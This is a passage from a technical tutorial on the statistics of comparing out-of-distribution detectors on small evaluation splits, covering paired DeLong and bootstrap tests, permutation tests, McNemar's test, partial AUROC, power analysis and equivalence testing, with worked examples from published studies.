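A bootstrap of FPR@95 has to recompute the threshold in every resample. If the threshold stays fixed, the interval reflects only the sampling of OOD inputs and leaves out the larger error from sampling the ID inputs that set the threshold. Even with recomputation, a resample of 20 ID inputs can only place the threshold at one of the few highest scores in the original split.

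Bomatter and colleagues prove a limit on the false-alarm rate of their detector that holds for any distribution of scores. If the target rate is $\alpha$ and there are $n$ ID inputs for calibration, then with probability $1-\delta$ the true rate is at most

$$\alpha+4\sqrt{\tfrac1n\ln\tfrac4\delta}+\sqrt{\tfrac1n\ln\tfrac2\delta}.$$

For a target of 5%, a $\delta$ of 0.05 and the 5,000 images in the paper's CIFAR-10 validation set, this guarantees only that the false-alarm rate is below 20%. For 40 inputs, the limit exceeds 100%. The detector's actual false-alarm rates on test images were close to their targets, much lower than the guaranteed limits. The limits are so loose partly because they hold for all thresholds at once, while the calculation behind the table is for a single threshold.

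With plenty of ID development data, it is better to set the threshold on that data and use the evaluation split only to count errors. The share of OOD inputs accepted is then an ordinary proportion, for which good small-sample intervals exist. Anglin simulated proportions from 0.5 to 0.95 with 10 to 250 inputs. The textbook interval and the ordinary percentile bootstrap were the least accurate, and the Wilson interval was among the more accurate. For an observed proportion of 0.88 on 30 inputs, the textbook interval runs from 0.76 to 0.996 and the Wilson interval from 0.72 to 0.955.

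The ceiling problem also occurs here. If a fixed threshold lets through none of 40 OOD inputs, the ordinary bootstrap gives an interval from 0% to 0%. Anglin adds one invented success and one invented failure to the data before resampling, which gives an interval from 0% to 7%. The Wilson interval runs from 0% to 9%.

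## Testing the difference between two scores

In the running example, Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC 0.06 higher than kNN distance, and their 95% intervals, 0.70 to 0.90 and 0.63 to 0.85, mostly overlap. Each interval describes how much one AUROC could change on another split, but the comparison depends on how much the difference between the two AUROCs could change.

### What overlapping intervals leave open

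Two symmetric 95% intervals stop overlapping once the gap between the estimates exceeds $1.96(\text{SE}_A+\text{SE}_B)$. If the estimates are independent, their difference is significant once the gap exceeds $1.96\sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2+\text{SE}_B^2}$, which is always smaller. In the running example, the standard errors are 0.050 and 0.056, so the intervals separate at a gap of 0.21, but the difference becomes significant at 0.15. A gap of 0.18 would therefore be significant even though the intervals overlap. If symmetric intervals do not overlap, the difference is significant.

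That calculation treats the two AUROCs as independent, but they are correlated because both are computed on the same 80 inputs. If the split contains several OOD inputs that closely resemble ID data, both scores will probably rank them too low, so both AUROCs fall and the difference between them hardly changes.

*Diagnostic performance of RIPASA versus modified Alvarado score in acute appendicitis* shows how much pairing can matter. The two appendicitis checklists it compared had AUROCs of 0.921 (interval 0.820 to 1.000) and 0.821 (0.659 to 0.984). The paired test gave a p-value of 0.030, whereas treating the AUROCs as independent gives about 0.31. The reported figures imply a correlation of roughly 0.86 between the two estimates.

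### The covariance term

For two AUROC estimates with correlation $r$, the squared standard error of their difference is

$$\text{SE}_{A-B}^2=\text{SE}_A^2+\text{SE}_B^2-2r\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B.$$

The last term, twice the covariance, removes the variation that the two estimates share. If their correlation is 0.6 in the running example, the standard error of the difference is 0.047. The observed difference of 0.06 is then 1.27 standard errors above zero, which gives a p-value of about 0.2.

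| Correlation of the AUROC estimates | Standard error of the difference | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.075 | −0.09 to 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.3 | 0.062 | −0.06 to 0.18 | 0.34 |
| 0.6 | 0.047 | −0.03 to 0.15 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.024 | 0.01 to 0.11 | 0.01 |

At a correlation of 0.6, the data are compatible with both a 15-point lead for Mahalanobis distance and a small lead for kNN distance, so they do not show that the two scores are equally good.

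The correlation $r$ is between the two AUROC estimates over repeated splits, not between the raw scores. A table of AUROCs and standard errors does not include $r$, but a reader can calculate how high it would have to be for a difference to be significant. In the running example, a lead of 0.06 is significant only if $r$ exceeds about 0.84. A correlation that high is plausible for two versions of Mahalanobis distance on the same layer, but less plausible for scores that work in different ways.

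High covariance can make a small gap more statistically significant than a large one. Robin, Turck and colleagues (2011) used *pROC*, a software package for ROC analysis, to smooth one score's ROC curve in several ways and test each result against the original curve. One method lowered the AUROC by 5.1 points, with a p-value of 0.0006. Another lowered it by 1.5 points, but the p-value was 0.0000006 because that curve varied more closely with the original across resamples.

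### The paired DeLong test

Someone who has the individual scores does not have to guess $r$. The paired test applies DeLong's formula for a single AUROC to differences in win rates.

1. Compute each OOD input's win rate under score A and under score B, and subtract the second from the first.
2. Do the same for each ID input.
3. Take the sample variance of the differences in each class, $s_{\text{OOD}}^2$ and $s_{\text{ID}}^2$, and combine them as $\text{SE}^2=s_{\text{OOD}}^2/m+s_{\text{ID}}^2/n$.
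4. Divide the difference in AUROC by this standard error and look up the p-value in the normal distribution. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the difference.

The covariance needs no separate calculation, because an input that both scores misrank equally badly has a difference of zero.

The four-against-four example can be extended to compare two scores. Score A is the original, and score B is the same except that it gives the first OOD input 0 instead of 4. Their AUROCs are 0.94 and 0.75.

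| Input | Win rate under A | Win rate under B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First OOD input | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Other three OOD inputs | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| First three ID inputs | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Last ID input | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

The differences have a variance of 0.141 among the OOD inputs and 0.016 among the ID inputs, so the standard error is 0.20. The lead of 0.19 is less than one standard error, with a p-value of 0.34. The table also shows that a single OOD input accounts for the entire lead. With 40 OOD and 40 ID inputs, a researcher can check for such inputs by sorting them by their difference in win rate and looking at the first few.

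Four inputs per class are too few for the normal approximation in the paired DeLong test, but the test becomes reliable at fairly small sample sizes. Chen, Samuelson and colleagues (2013), in *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers*, simulated two scores with equal true AUROCs and a correlation of 0.6, drawing 20,000 datasets per setting. With 50 inputs per class, the test wrongly found a difference in 4.5% to 5.1% of datasets, close to the intended 5%.

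These results hold for two finished scores on one held-out split. Cross-validation violates this condition because its rounds share fitting data. In *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of models with equal expected performance on forest cover data. Applying DeLong's test to scores from 10-fold cross-validation, they found a difference in 21% of cases. Repeating the cross-validation 30 times raised this to 77%, because the test treats each repetition as new evidence.

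### The paired bootstrap

The paired bootstrap resamples inputs and carries both scores along with each of them.

1. Draw a stratified resample of the inputs, as for a single AUROC.
2. Compute the AUROC of A and the AUROC of B on these same drawn inputs, and subtract.
3. Repeat several thousand times and read the 95% interval from the percentiles of the differences.

Robin and colleagues compute a p-value by dividing the observed difference by the standard deviation of the resampled differences and comparing the result with the normal distribution. Their software draws 2,000 resamples by default. In their experience, this is enough to make only the first significant digit of a confidence interval's limits reliable, and a reliable second digit requires 10,000 resamples.

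The most damaging programming mistake is to draw one set of inputs for A and another for B. The program runs normally, but it estimates the standard error for independent samples, which in the running example is 0.075 instead of the correct 0.047.

*TriScore* uses the paired bootstrap on a large scale to compare its detector with GEN, an entropy-based score. The detector combines three scores from one image classifier: the overall strength of its outputs (energy), how close its decision is to changing, and how stable the decision is when the image is flipped or cropped. The OOD inputs are ImageNet photographs altered by ten kinds of attack to make the classifier err. The paper compares the two methods' average AUROC over the ten attacks, using 500 resamples.

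| Classifier | TriScore | GEN | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 62.14 | 55.58 | +6.57 (6.21 to 6.93) |
| RegNet | 72.05 | 70.17 | +1.88 (1.51 to 2.26) |
| ViT-B/16 | 63.10 | 62.02 | +1.09 (0.71 to 1.50) |
| Swin-T | 65.90 | 65.46 | +0.44 (0.07 to 0.82) |

On Swin-T, the separate intervals overlap (65.61 to 66.18 and 65.19 to 65.76), but the interval for the difference excludes zero. Pairing made little difference, since the paired interval extends 0.38 on either side and would have extended about 0.40 if the two averages had been independent. The two detectors' averages therefore seem to have varied almost independently. The overlap was misleading only because the squares of the standard errors add, rather than the standard errors themselves.

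The Swin-T result is the least certain of the four. The resampling treated the ten attacked sets as independent, although all of them contain altered ImageNet photographs. If the sets share photographs, an unusual one affects several AUROCs at once. Resampling photographs, each with all its altered versions, would account for this. The Swin-T interval would include zero if it were about a fifth wider. Even if the lead is real, TriScore orders only about 4 more pairs in 1,000 correctly. The test also omits the detector PRO, which was second to TriScore on ResNet-50 and RegNet, by only 1.7 and 0.95 points.

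### Swapping ranks within inputs

A permutation test asks what gaps would arise if it made no difference which score was which.

1. Replace the values of each score by their ranks among all $m+n$ inputs, ranking A and B separately.
2. For each input, toss a coin. On heads, exchange its rank under A with its rank under B.
3. Compute both AUROCs from the resulting ranks, counting ties as one half, and subtract.
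4. Repeat the last two steps several thousand times and count how often the difference is at least as far from zero as the observed one. The p-value follows from this count as in the permutation test against chance.

*Extending greedy feature selection algorithms to multiple solutions* recommends permutation tests of this kind for small samples and for measures such as AUROC that depend on all predictions together. It swaps the predictions themselves, as does *ProMMF_Kron*, a 2026 paper on predicting how stomach cancer responds to immunotherapy. This works when both models output probabilities, but it fails for two distances in different units. Squared Mahalanobis distances can run into the hundreds, while the kNN distance between two representations of length 1 never exceeds 2. After a swap of raw values, every input with a Mahalanobis value would outrank every input with a kNN value. With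 40 inputs per class, the random swaps alone would give the permuted differences a standard deviation of about 0.11, so the test would miss most real differences. Robin and colleagues use ranks for this reason, and their version ranks the inputs again after each round of swaps to break ties.

In the four-against-four example, A and B give different ranks to only four of the eight inputs, so there are 16 distinct patterns of swaps. Four of them produce a gap of at least 0.19 in either direction, so the exact p-value is 0.25. If two scores disagree on the ranks of $j$ inputs, the p-value cannot fall below $2/2^j$, because reversing every swap produces the same gap with the opposite sign. The difference between two scores that rank nearly all inputs alike may therefore be unable to reach significance on a tiny split.

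The swap test's null hypothesis is that the two scores are interchangeable within each input, which is a stricter condition than equal AUROCs. The test also gives no confidence interval for the difference. Because of these drawbacks, it is most useful when the other methods' standard errors are unreliable.

| Situation | Suitable procedure |
|---|---|
| Two finished scores, one held-out split, AUROC over the whole curve | Paired DeLong test |
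| An average over several OOD sets, part of a curve, FPR@95, or inputs in groups | Paired bootstrap, drawing whole groups if there are any |
| Only a handful of inputs in one class | Rank-swap permutation test |

Robin and colleagues found in simulations that DeLong and bootstrap p-values agree very closely. The DeLong test is the simplest choice for the running example, and the bootstrap can serve as a check on the code.

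### McNemar's test compares verdicts

McNemar's test often appears in comparisons of classifiers, but it answers a different question from the procedures above. It takes two detectors that already have thresholds and looks only at the inputs on which exactly one of them is wrong. Let $b$ be the number that only the first gets wrong and $c$ the number that only the second gets wrong. If they are equally error-prone, $b$ and $c$ should be similar, and

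$$\frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. For fewer than 20 disagreements, *Evaluation metrics and statistical tests for machine learning* uses the binomial distribution instead. It also advises running the test on one class at a time, so that false alarms and misses stay separate.

Applying one score at two thresholds shows why the result doesn't measure a difference in AUROC. Suppose that, with 400 ID and 400 OOD inputs, the first threshold accepts 95% of the ID inputs and the second accepts 85%. The second threshold adds 40 false alarms and removes none, so the statistic on the ID inputs is 38, which is highly significant. The AUROC is the same in both cases because the score hasn't changed. If the second threshold also catches 40 more OOD inputs, counting all errors together gives $b=c=40$ and a statistic near zero, which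 hides both changes.

*COMBOOD* (Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues, 2026) uses McNemar's test to support a claim about AUROC. The paper compares a detector that adds a kNN term to a Mahalanobis term with kNN distance alone, and reports that the detector's improvements in AUROC are statistically significant on most of its benchmark datasets. It gives no thresholds, counts or p-values. The claim may be true, but McNemar's test compares binary verdicts, so it cannot establish a difference in AUROC.

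Their experiment on scanned documents does include error counts. Out of 500 test images, kNN distance misclassified 79 and COMBOOD misclassified 39. We cannot calculate $b$ and $c$ from these totals, because both detectors may have misclassified some of the same images. But $b-c$ must be 40, and $b+c$ must lie between 40 (if kNN distance also misclassified every image that COMBOOD did) and 118 (if they misclassified no images in common). The statistic is therefore between 12.9 and 38, and the p-value is at most 0.0003. If the images were independent, this is strong evidence that COMBOOD makes fewer errors at the thresholds used. The AUROCs on the two document sets rose by only 1.2 and 0.9 points, and testing whether those gains are significant with a paired DeLong test would require the individual scores.

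McNemar's test is the right choice when the researcher wants the comparison to include the thresholds. The appendicitis study ran it separately on sensitivity (the share of true cases found) and specificity (the share of healthy patients correctly cleared). The p-value was 0.0009 for the difference in sensitivity and 1 for the difference in specificity. To compare OOD detectors fairly, a researcher can set both thresholds to the same false-alarm rate on separate ID data, then test the verdicts on the OOD inputs.

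### Equal AUROCs on crossing curves

Two scores can have the same AUROC but differ greatly in usefulness when only a few false alarms are acceptable. Suppose scores A and B both give ID inputs a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Under A, the OOD scores have mean 1.19 and standard deviation 1. Under B, they have mean 1.88 and standard deviation 2, so some OOD inputs score extremely high and others fall in the middle of the ID range. Both A and B have an AUROC of 0.80.

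| Share of ID inputs flagged | OOD inputs caught by A | OOD inputs caught by B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13% | 41% |
| 5% | 32% | 55% |
| 10% | 46% | 62% |
| 31% | 76% | 76% |
| 50% | 88% | 83% |

The ROC curves cross at a false-alarm rate of 31%. The moderator from the introduction would want B, which catches three times as many OOD inputs as A at a false-alarm rate of 1%, while the ship's operator might prefer A. The true difference in AUROC is zero, so testing that difference could not help either of them choose, however large the evaluation set.

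*TriScore* reports a case on RegNet where the ranking of two detectors depends on the metric. The combined detector has an average AUROC of 72.0 over the ten attacks, compared with 70.3 for its energy component alone. But at a threshold that flags 5% of ID images, the combined detector catches 10.5% of attacked images, pooled over all attacks, while energy alone catches 16.9%. The combined detector does better at lower thresholds, which raises its AUROC. To catch 95% of attacked images, it flags 71% of ID images on average, compared with 83% for energy.

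Partial AUROC measures the area under one section of the curve, such as the section where the false-alarm rate is at most 10%. A perfect score has an area of 0.10 there and a random one has 0.005. Because these numbers are hard to read, Robin and colleagues offer a standardised version,

$$\frac12\left(1+\frac{\text{area}-\text{area}_{\text{random}}}{\text{area}_{\text{perfect}}-\text{area}_{\text{random}}}\right),$$

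which again runs from 0.5 for a random score to 1 for a perfect one. In the Gaussian example, the partial areas are 0.030 for A and 0.053 for B, which become 0.63 and 0.75.

The result depends heavily on which section of the ROC curve is compared. Robin and colleagues compared a neurological rating with a blood protein as predictors of poor recovery in 141 patients with a brain haemorrhage. For false-alarm rates of up to 10%, the areas were 3.1% and 3.0% out of a possible 10% (p = 0.8). In the section where the predictors catch at least 90% of poor outcomes, the areas were 4.3% and 1.4% (p = 0.005). A permutation test of the whole curves, which adds up the absolute distance between them, also found a difference (p = 0.004). But Robin and colleagues wanted to select patients for special care with few false alarms, so they concluded that the two predictors did not differ significantly in the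 range relevant to that purpose.

Partial AUROC is appropriate when the intended use rules out most thresholds and the researcher fixes the section of the curve in advance, because choosing it after seeing the curves would make it easy to find a favourable one. DeLong's test as described above does not cover partial areas, so Robin and colleagues and *Ready to ROC?*, a tutorial on planning such studies, use the bootstrap.

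Partial AUROC is less precise than full AUROC. With 40 ID inputs, the section of the curve up to a 10% false-alarm rate depends on the four highest ID scores, not on the order of the rest. Even with 141 patients, the interval for the rating's partial area of 3.1% ran from 1.6% to 5.0%. On a split the size of the running example, partial AUROC will rarely distinguish two scores unless the difference is very large, and a plot of both curves may be more informative.

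### When one score contains the other

Researchers often test whether combining an existing score with a new one improves detection, but it may not. Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give an example with two independent scores that both follow a standard Gaussian on ID inputs. On OOD inputs, the first has a mean of 1 and the second a mean of −1. The first score alone has an AUROC of 0.76, but the sum has the same distribution on ID and OOD inputs and therefore an AUROC of 0.5. Subtracting the second score from the first would give 0.84.

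This is a good reason to fit the weights to labelled data, as Lee and colleagues did for Mahalanobis distances from several layers. However, the DeLong test becomes unreliable if it is run on the same inputs used to fit the weights. If $S_2$ carries no information in the combination $S_1+wS_2$, the fitted $w$ will be close to zero, and the combination will order almost every pair as $S_1$ does. The small remaining difference in AUROC also tends to favour the combination, because $w$ was fitted to these inputs. Over repeated samples, the differences cluster near zero instead of following the normal distribution that the test assumes. The DeLong standard error also treats $w$ as known in advance.

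*Limited Incremental Value of Six Haemogram-Derived Inflammatory Indices for Detecting Endometrial Carcinoma* summarises simulations by Demler and colleagues in which, despite such overfitting, the test declared a difference far less often than the nominal 5% when there was none. The test also tended to miss real improvements, so a non-significant result for a fitted combination is weak evidence that the added score is useless.

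*One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers* considers AUROC tests of such nested models invalid and recommends testing the weight of the added score directly, for example with a likelihood-ratio test, which checks whether the data are much more probable with the new score than without it. Chen and colleagues reply that the problem comes from reusing the data. DeLong's method assumes two fixed scores and independent test inputs, and they see no problem with it under those conditions, even if one score contains the other. They also found that the likelihood-ratio test has problems on small samples. When they added a useless 16th feature to 15 others, the test produced false positives in 10.3% of simulated datasets with 60 negatives and 30 positives, and in 6.7% with twice as many of each.

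The two approaches also test different hypotheses. The likelihood-ratio test checks whether the added score carries any extra information. The DeLong test on new inputs checks whether the combination, with its fitted weights, ranks inputs better than the original score. If the weights are badly estimated, a useful added score can pass the first test and fail the second. The second hypothesis is normally the relevant one for choosing a detector, so the researcher should fit the weights on development data, freeze them, and run the paired DeLong test on the evaluation split.

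A combination without fitted weights avoids the problem. TriScore standardises its three components on ID data and uses no OOD labels, so an ordinary paired test can compare it with a single component. COMBOOD adds its two terms without weights, so a paired DeLong test against kNN distance would be valid in that respect. However, Rajasekaran and colleagues compared values of the ridge constant in the Mahalanobis term on the test sets and report that a value of 1 worked well throughout. A paired test would treat that constant as fixed in advance, so it could not correct for any advantage gained by choosing it this way.

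## Working out what a small split can reveal

In the running example, the paired test gave a p-value of about 0.2 for a lead of 0.06. Either Mahalanobis distance has no real lead over kNN distance, or 40 inputs per class are too few to show one. To judge between these explanations, a researcher needs to know the power of the test, which can be calculated in a few minutes, ideally before collecting any inputs.

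### Why 2.8 standard errors

The paired test finds a difference when the observed gap is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Over repeated splits, the observed gap varies around the true difference with a standard deviation of one standard error. If the true difference is exactly 1.96 standard errors, half of all splits fall short of the threshold, so the power is 50%. For a power of 80%, the true difference has to lie another 0.842 standard errors higher, because a normally distributed value exceeds its mean minus 0.842 standard deviations 80% of the time. The minimum detectable difference is therefore

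$$(1.96+0.842)\times\text{SE}_{A-B}\approx2.8\times\text{SE}_{A-B}.$$

With a correlation of 0.6 between the two AUROC estimates, the standard error of the difference in the running example is 0.047 and the minimum detectable difference is 0.13. A true lead of 0.06 is 1.27 standard errors, which is 0.69 below the significance threshold of 1.96. The test would detect such a lead in about 24% of splits.

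Differences smaller than the "minimum detectable" one sometimes reach significance. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), which compares ways of helping language models answer questions about videos, uses the same two constants and describes smaller effects as "not undetectable, only more often missed than found". This is slightly too pessimistic, because in the running example the test would detect a true difference between 0.093 and 0.13 more often than it would miss it.

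Some papers use "minimum detectable effect" differently. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) compares AI agents on 60 tasks with an exact test that needs at least six changed outcomes, all in the same direction, to reach significance. It calls the resulting 10 percentage points the minimum detectable effect, but this is the smallest observed effect that can be significant. A true improvement on 10% of tasks would reach it only 56% of the time, and 80% power would require a true improvement of about 13 points. The paper also calculates that the test would detect a true improvement of 5 points just 7.9% of the time, and that detecting it reliably would take 157 tasks.

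A power calculation should use the smallest difference that would matter in practice. Power calculated from the observed difference only restates the p-value, since it is always about 50% when the p-value is exactly 0.05. *Ready to ROC?* recommends choosing the smallest important difference in advance, based on the benefits and drawbacks in the application, because no universal benchmark exists. For example, kNN distance requires storing every reference representation, so a user with little memory may want it only if it correctly orders at least 5 more pairs in 100 than the alternative.

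Few researchers do such calculations, at least in one field that relies heavily on ROC curves. *Ready to ROC?* cites a review of 239 eyewitness memory experiments, 65 of which included a power analysis. Most of these analyses were for a different statistical test, and only three gave enough information to be fully reproduced.

### How many inputs a comparison needs

The standard error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of inputs, so halving the minimum detectable difference requires four times as many inputs. To detect a true lead of 0.06 with 80% power, the standard error has to be 0.06/2.8, or 0.021. That requires roughly 195 inputs per class instead of 40.

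| Inputs per class | Minimum detectable difference, correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.6 | Correlation 0.9 | Power for a true lead of 0.06, correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.249 | 0.189 | 0.097 | 14% |
| 50 | 0.156 | 0.119 | 0.061 | 29% |
| 100 | 0.110 | 0.084 | 0.043 | 52% |
| 500 | 0.049 | 0.037 | 0.019 | over 99% |
| 5,000 | 0.016 | 0.012 | 0.006 | almost 100% |

The table assumes independent inputs, classes of equal size, a two-sided test at the 0.05 level, and the Hanley-McNeil standard errors for AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.74. If inputs share templates or patients, the effective sample size should replace the number of inputs. The table also assumes a fixed model, so it leaves out variation between training seeds, which adding inputs cannot reduce. The first row is only a rough guide because a score that beats an AUROC of 0.80 by 0.19 has an AUROC of 0.99, where the standard error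 is much smaller than the one used here.

*Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests* (Emir, Can and colleagues, 2026) makes similar calculations for two medical tests on the same patients. One test has an AUROC of 0.80 and the other is better by the stated difference. Detecting that difference with 80% power, when the test results are continuous, requires the following numbers of patients per class.

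| True difference | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2,807 | 909 |
| 0.04 | 693 | 225 |
| 0.06 | 304 | 100 |
| 0.10 | 107 | 36 |

The correlation here is between the test results themselves, and the correlation between the AUROC estimates is usually slightly lower. The running example's 195 inputs fall between 100 and 304. The covariance formula printed in the paper has an extra factor of 2, which would count the shared variation twice.

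Emir and colleagues report that they confirmed their calculations with 5,000 simulated datasets per scenario. But in every row of their main tables, the simulated power equals the calculated power to three decimals. At 80% power, an estimate from 5,000 runs has a standard error of about 0.006, so this agreement is hard to explain, and the simulations add little support for the calculations.

Repeated runs on the same inputs can also reduce noise if a score involves randomness, such as dropout at test time, but they don't help with a deterministic distance score. In an example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers the minimum detectable difference between two language models from 13.2% to 7.5%. Based on those two figures, even unlimited answers would leave it at about 6.6%, because the rest of the variance comes from the choice of questions.

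### Simulating the test

The formula may be unreliable when a class has fewer than about 25 inputs, when an AUROC is close to 1, or when inputs come in groups. In these cases, simulation can replace it. *Ready to ROC?* provides software for this, but a short program is enough to compare two scores on the same inputs.

1. Choose the two true AUROCs, the class sizes and the correlation between the scores within each class.
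2. Draw a pair of correlated Gaussian scores for each ID input, both with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
3. Do the same for each OOD input, but with higher means. A mean of 1.19 gives an AUROC of 0.80, and a mean of 0.91 gives 0.74.
4. Run the planned test on these scores, exactly as on the real data.
5. Repeat the last three steps several thousand times. The share of significant results is the power.
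6. Run the whole simulation again with equal AUROCs. The share of significant results should now be close to 5%.

An estimated power near 24% is accurate to within about 3 percentage points with 1,000 repetitions and about 1 point with 10,000.

Real scores may be far from Gaussian. If enough development inputs have both scores, the researcher can sample from those inputs with replacement instead, keeping each input's two scores together. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) uses real differences between two systems to estimate power, and creates cases with no difference by randomly swapping the two systems' scores on each item. If the two scores are distances in different units, the researcher has to swap their ranks rather than their raw values. The paper also reports each test's highest false-positive rate across settings, because a test with a good average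 rate can still fail in one of them.

The last step of the recipe matters because a test that produces too many false positives will also seem powerful. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) compared a paired test based on the normal distribution with a permutation test. The normal-based test had more power, especially with few human-labelled examples. But when the paper supplemented those examples with automatic ratings, the normal-based test could also produce too many false positives on small samples, while the permutation test remained reliable. Some of the normal-based test's apparent advantage in that setting may therefore have come from false positives.

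### When only one class is small

Evaluation sets often have many ID inputs and few OOD inputs. Adding more ID inputs then helps much less than one would expect from the total count, because it shrinks only the ID term in DeLong's formula.

If a score has an AUROC of 0.80 on 25 OOD and 25 ID inputs, its Hanley-McNeil standard error is 0.063. With 5,000 ID inputs, the standard error is still 0.053, and adding more would barely lower it. For the comparison of Mahalanobis and kNN distance, the same increase in ID inputs lowers the minimum detectable difference only from 0.17 to 0.14, so a lead of 0.06 would still be too small to detect reliably.

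How much the larger class reduces the standard error depends on the shape of the score distributions. The Hanley-McNeil shortcut assumes exponential distributions, for which most of the variance at this AUROC comes from the OOD inputs. For two Gaussians with equal spread, both classes contribute equally to the variance, and the standard error falls from 0.062 to 0.044. A researcher with development data can compute DeLong's two variance terms to see which class is worth enlarging.

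### Why significant gaps are too large on average

With 40 inputs per class and a standard error of 0.047, an observed gap must exceed 0.093 to be significant. If Mahalanobis distance truly leads by 0.06, every significant result in its favour overstates the lead by a factor of at least 1.5. The average significant lead would be 0.12, twice the true value.

| Inputs per class | Smallest significant gap | Average significant gap when the true lead is 0.06 |
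|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.132 | 0.167 |
| 40 | 0.093 | 0.121 |
| 100 | 0.058 | 0.083 |
| 195 | 0.042 | 0.067 |

The exaggeration comes from selection. The observed gaps average 0.06 over all splits, significant or not. If researchers publish only the significant results, readers see only the splits in which chance widened the gap. *Ready to ROC?* warns that small samples can produce inflated significant effects that fail to replicate. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends a power analysis before any comparison and cites work by Card and colleagues (2020) on the same problem in tests of language models.

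An inflated estimate can also make the next experiment too small. Someone who trusts a published lead of 0.12 would calculate that about 50 inputs per class are enough for a replication. If the true lead is 0.06, that replication would have a power of only 29%, and its likely failure might look like evidence that the first result was entirely false.

### No difference found and no difference

A non-significant result is weak evidence of equality when the test had little power. To show that two scores are equally good for practical purposes, a researcher needs an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out every difference large enough to matter.

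Suppose a difference of less than 0.05 in either direction would not affect the choice of detector. Showing that the difference is that small requires rejecting both the possibility that Mahalanobis distance leads by 0.05 or more and the possibility that kNN distance does, each with a one-sided test at the 0.05 level. This is equivalent to checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −0.05 and 0.05.

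In the running example, the 90% interval is 0.06 ± 1.645 × 0.047, or −0.02 to 0.14. It extends beyond 0.05, so the scores do not pass the equivalence test. The 95% interval, −0.03 to 0.15, includes zero, so the test for a difference does not show one either, and the comparison is undecided.

A split of this size could not have shown equivalence at this margin. The 90% interval extends 0.078 on either side of the estimate, so it would reach beyond 0.05 even if the observed difference were exactly zero. Equivalence can be shown only with around 100 or more inputs per class. Reaching 80% power takes about 300 per class if the true difference is zero, and about 600 if it is 0.02. Showing that two scores are practically equal can therefore take more data than showing that one is better.

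A difference can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. For example, TriScore led GEN by 0.44 points on Swin-T, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.82. If leads under 1 point don't matter, the two detectors are equivalent in practice, even though TriScore is probably slightly better on those attacks.

The margin should be set before anyone sees the results, since a wide enough margin makes any two scores equivalent. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) compares language models using a margin of 2 points and adds test examples until it can establish either a difference or equivalence. This saves data when the answer is clear early, but it requires a procedure designed for repeated checks, because running an ordinary test after every new batch makes a significant result more likely to occur by chance.

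### Twenty-five ID images in a segmentation study

Published comparisons do use splits this small. *Better than Average* (Guarino, Winklmayr and colleagues, 2026) studies models that assign every pixel of an image to a class, such as "tumour" or "background". These models can also give an uncertainty value for each pixel, and an OOD detector has to combine these values into one score per image. The paper compares several ways to do this, including a plain average over all pixels, averages over the predicted classes, and a statistical model that combines several scores.

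The paper describes its test sets as balanced, but the counts in its appendix vary widely. The last column gives the minimum detectable difference under the same assumptions as before, with AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.74 and a correlation of 0.6.

| Test set | ID images | OOD images | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung scans, nodules with a different texture | 84 | 20 | 0.16 |
| Worms, with other nematodes as OOD | 25 | 47 | 0.14 |
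| Synthetic tissue (two sets) | 25 | 50 | 0.14 |
| Worms, with protists as OOD | 25 | 82 | 0.12 |
| Crops seen from a drone, with handheld photographs as OOD | 26 | 159 | 0.11 |
| Lung scans, malignant nodules | 53 | 93 | 0.10 |
| Colon tissue from another medical centre (two tasks) | 193 | 356 | 0.05 |
| Video-game streets, with real streets as OOD | 300 | 300 | 0.05 |

On seven of the ten sets, the test would reliably detect only differences of about 0.10 or more. Scores computed from the same uncertainty values may well be correlated more strongly than the 0.6 used here, and a correlation of 0.9 would roughly halve the smallest difference the test could reliably detect.

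The study could have used more than 25 ID images, because a program generates the synthetic tissue images. It also used only 82 of the 1,003 images in the protist collection. Using all 1,003 would lower the minimum detectable difference just from 0.12 to about 0.10, because the 25 ID images would then be the main source of noise.

Guarino and colleagues nevertheless report a statistically significant top group of three scores (two class-based averages and the combined model). They drew 500 bootstrap samples from each test set, computed every score's AUROC on each sample, and compared the results with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. This test assumes independent observations, but the bootstrap samples all come from the same images, and a researcher can draw as many as they like. In the running example, Mahalanobis distance would have the higher AUROC in about 90% of paired bootstrap samples.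 A signed-rank test on 500 of them would give a p-value far below one in a billion, although the paired test on the actual inputs gives 0.2.

The study's figures suggest that this happened. For a second task, predicting which segmentations are wrong, the study reports p-values close to machine precision, the relative rounding error of computer arithmetic (typically about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶). A one-sided signed-rank test on ten averages, one per test set, cannot give a p-value below 1 in 1,024, so the test must have treated the bootstrap samples as data.

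The reported ranking may still be right. Averaging over ten test sets reduces noise, and if all images were independent, the minimum detectable difference between two averages would be about 0.035. The colon-tissue images appear in two of the sets, so the actual minimum is somewhat higher. Establishing the top group would require a bootstrap interval for the difference between each pair of averages, with shared images resampled together.

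### Fi-ImageNet-1k and its 655 images

In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) examine how much their small OOD set affects their results. The OOD set contains 655 images from ImageNet's validation set that turned out to show none of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the ID set contains 48,365 images. They tested 21 detectors on eight image classifiers. The lowest FPR@95 was 64.4%, so even the best combination of detector and classifier accepted almost two thirds of the OOD images.

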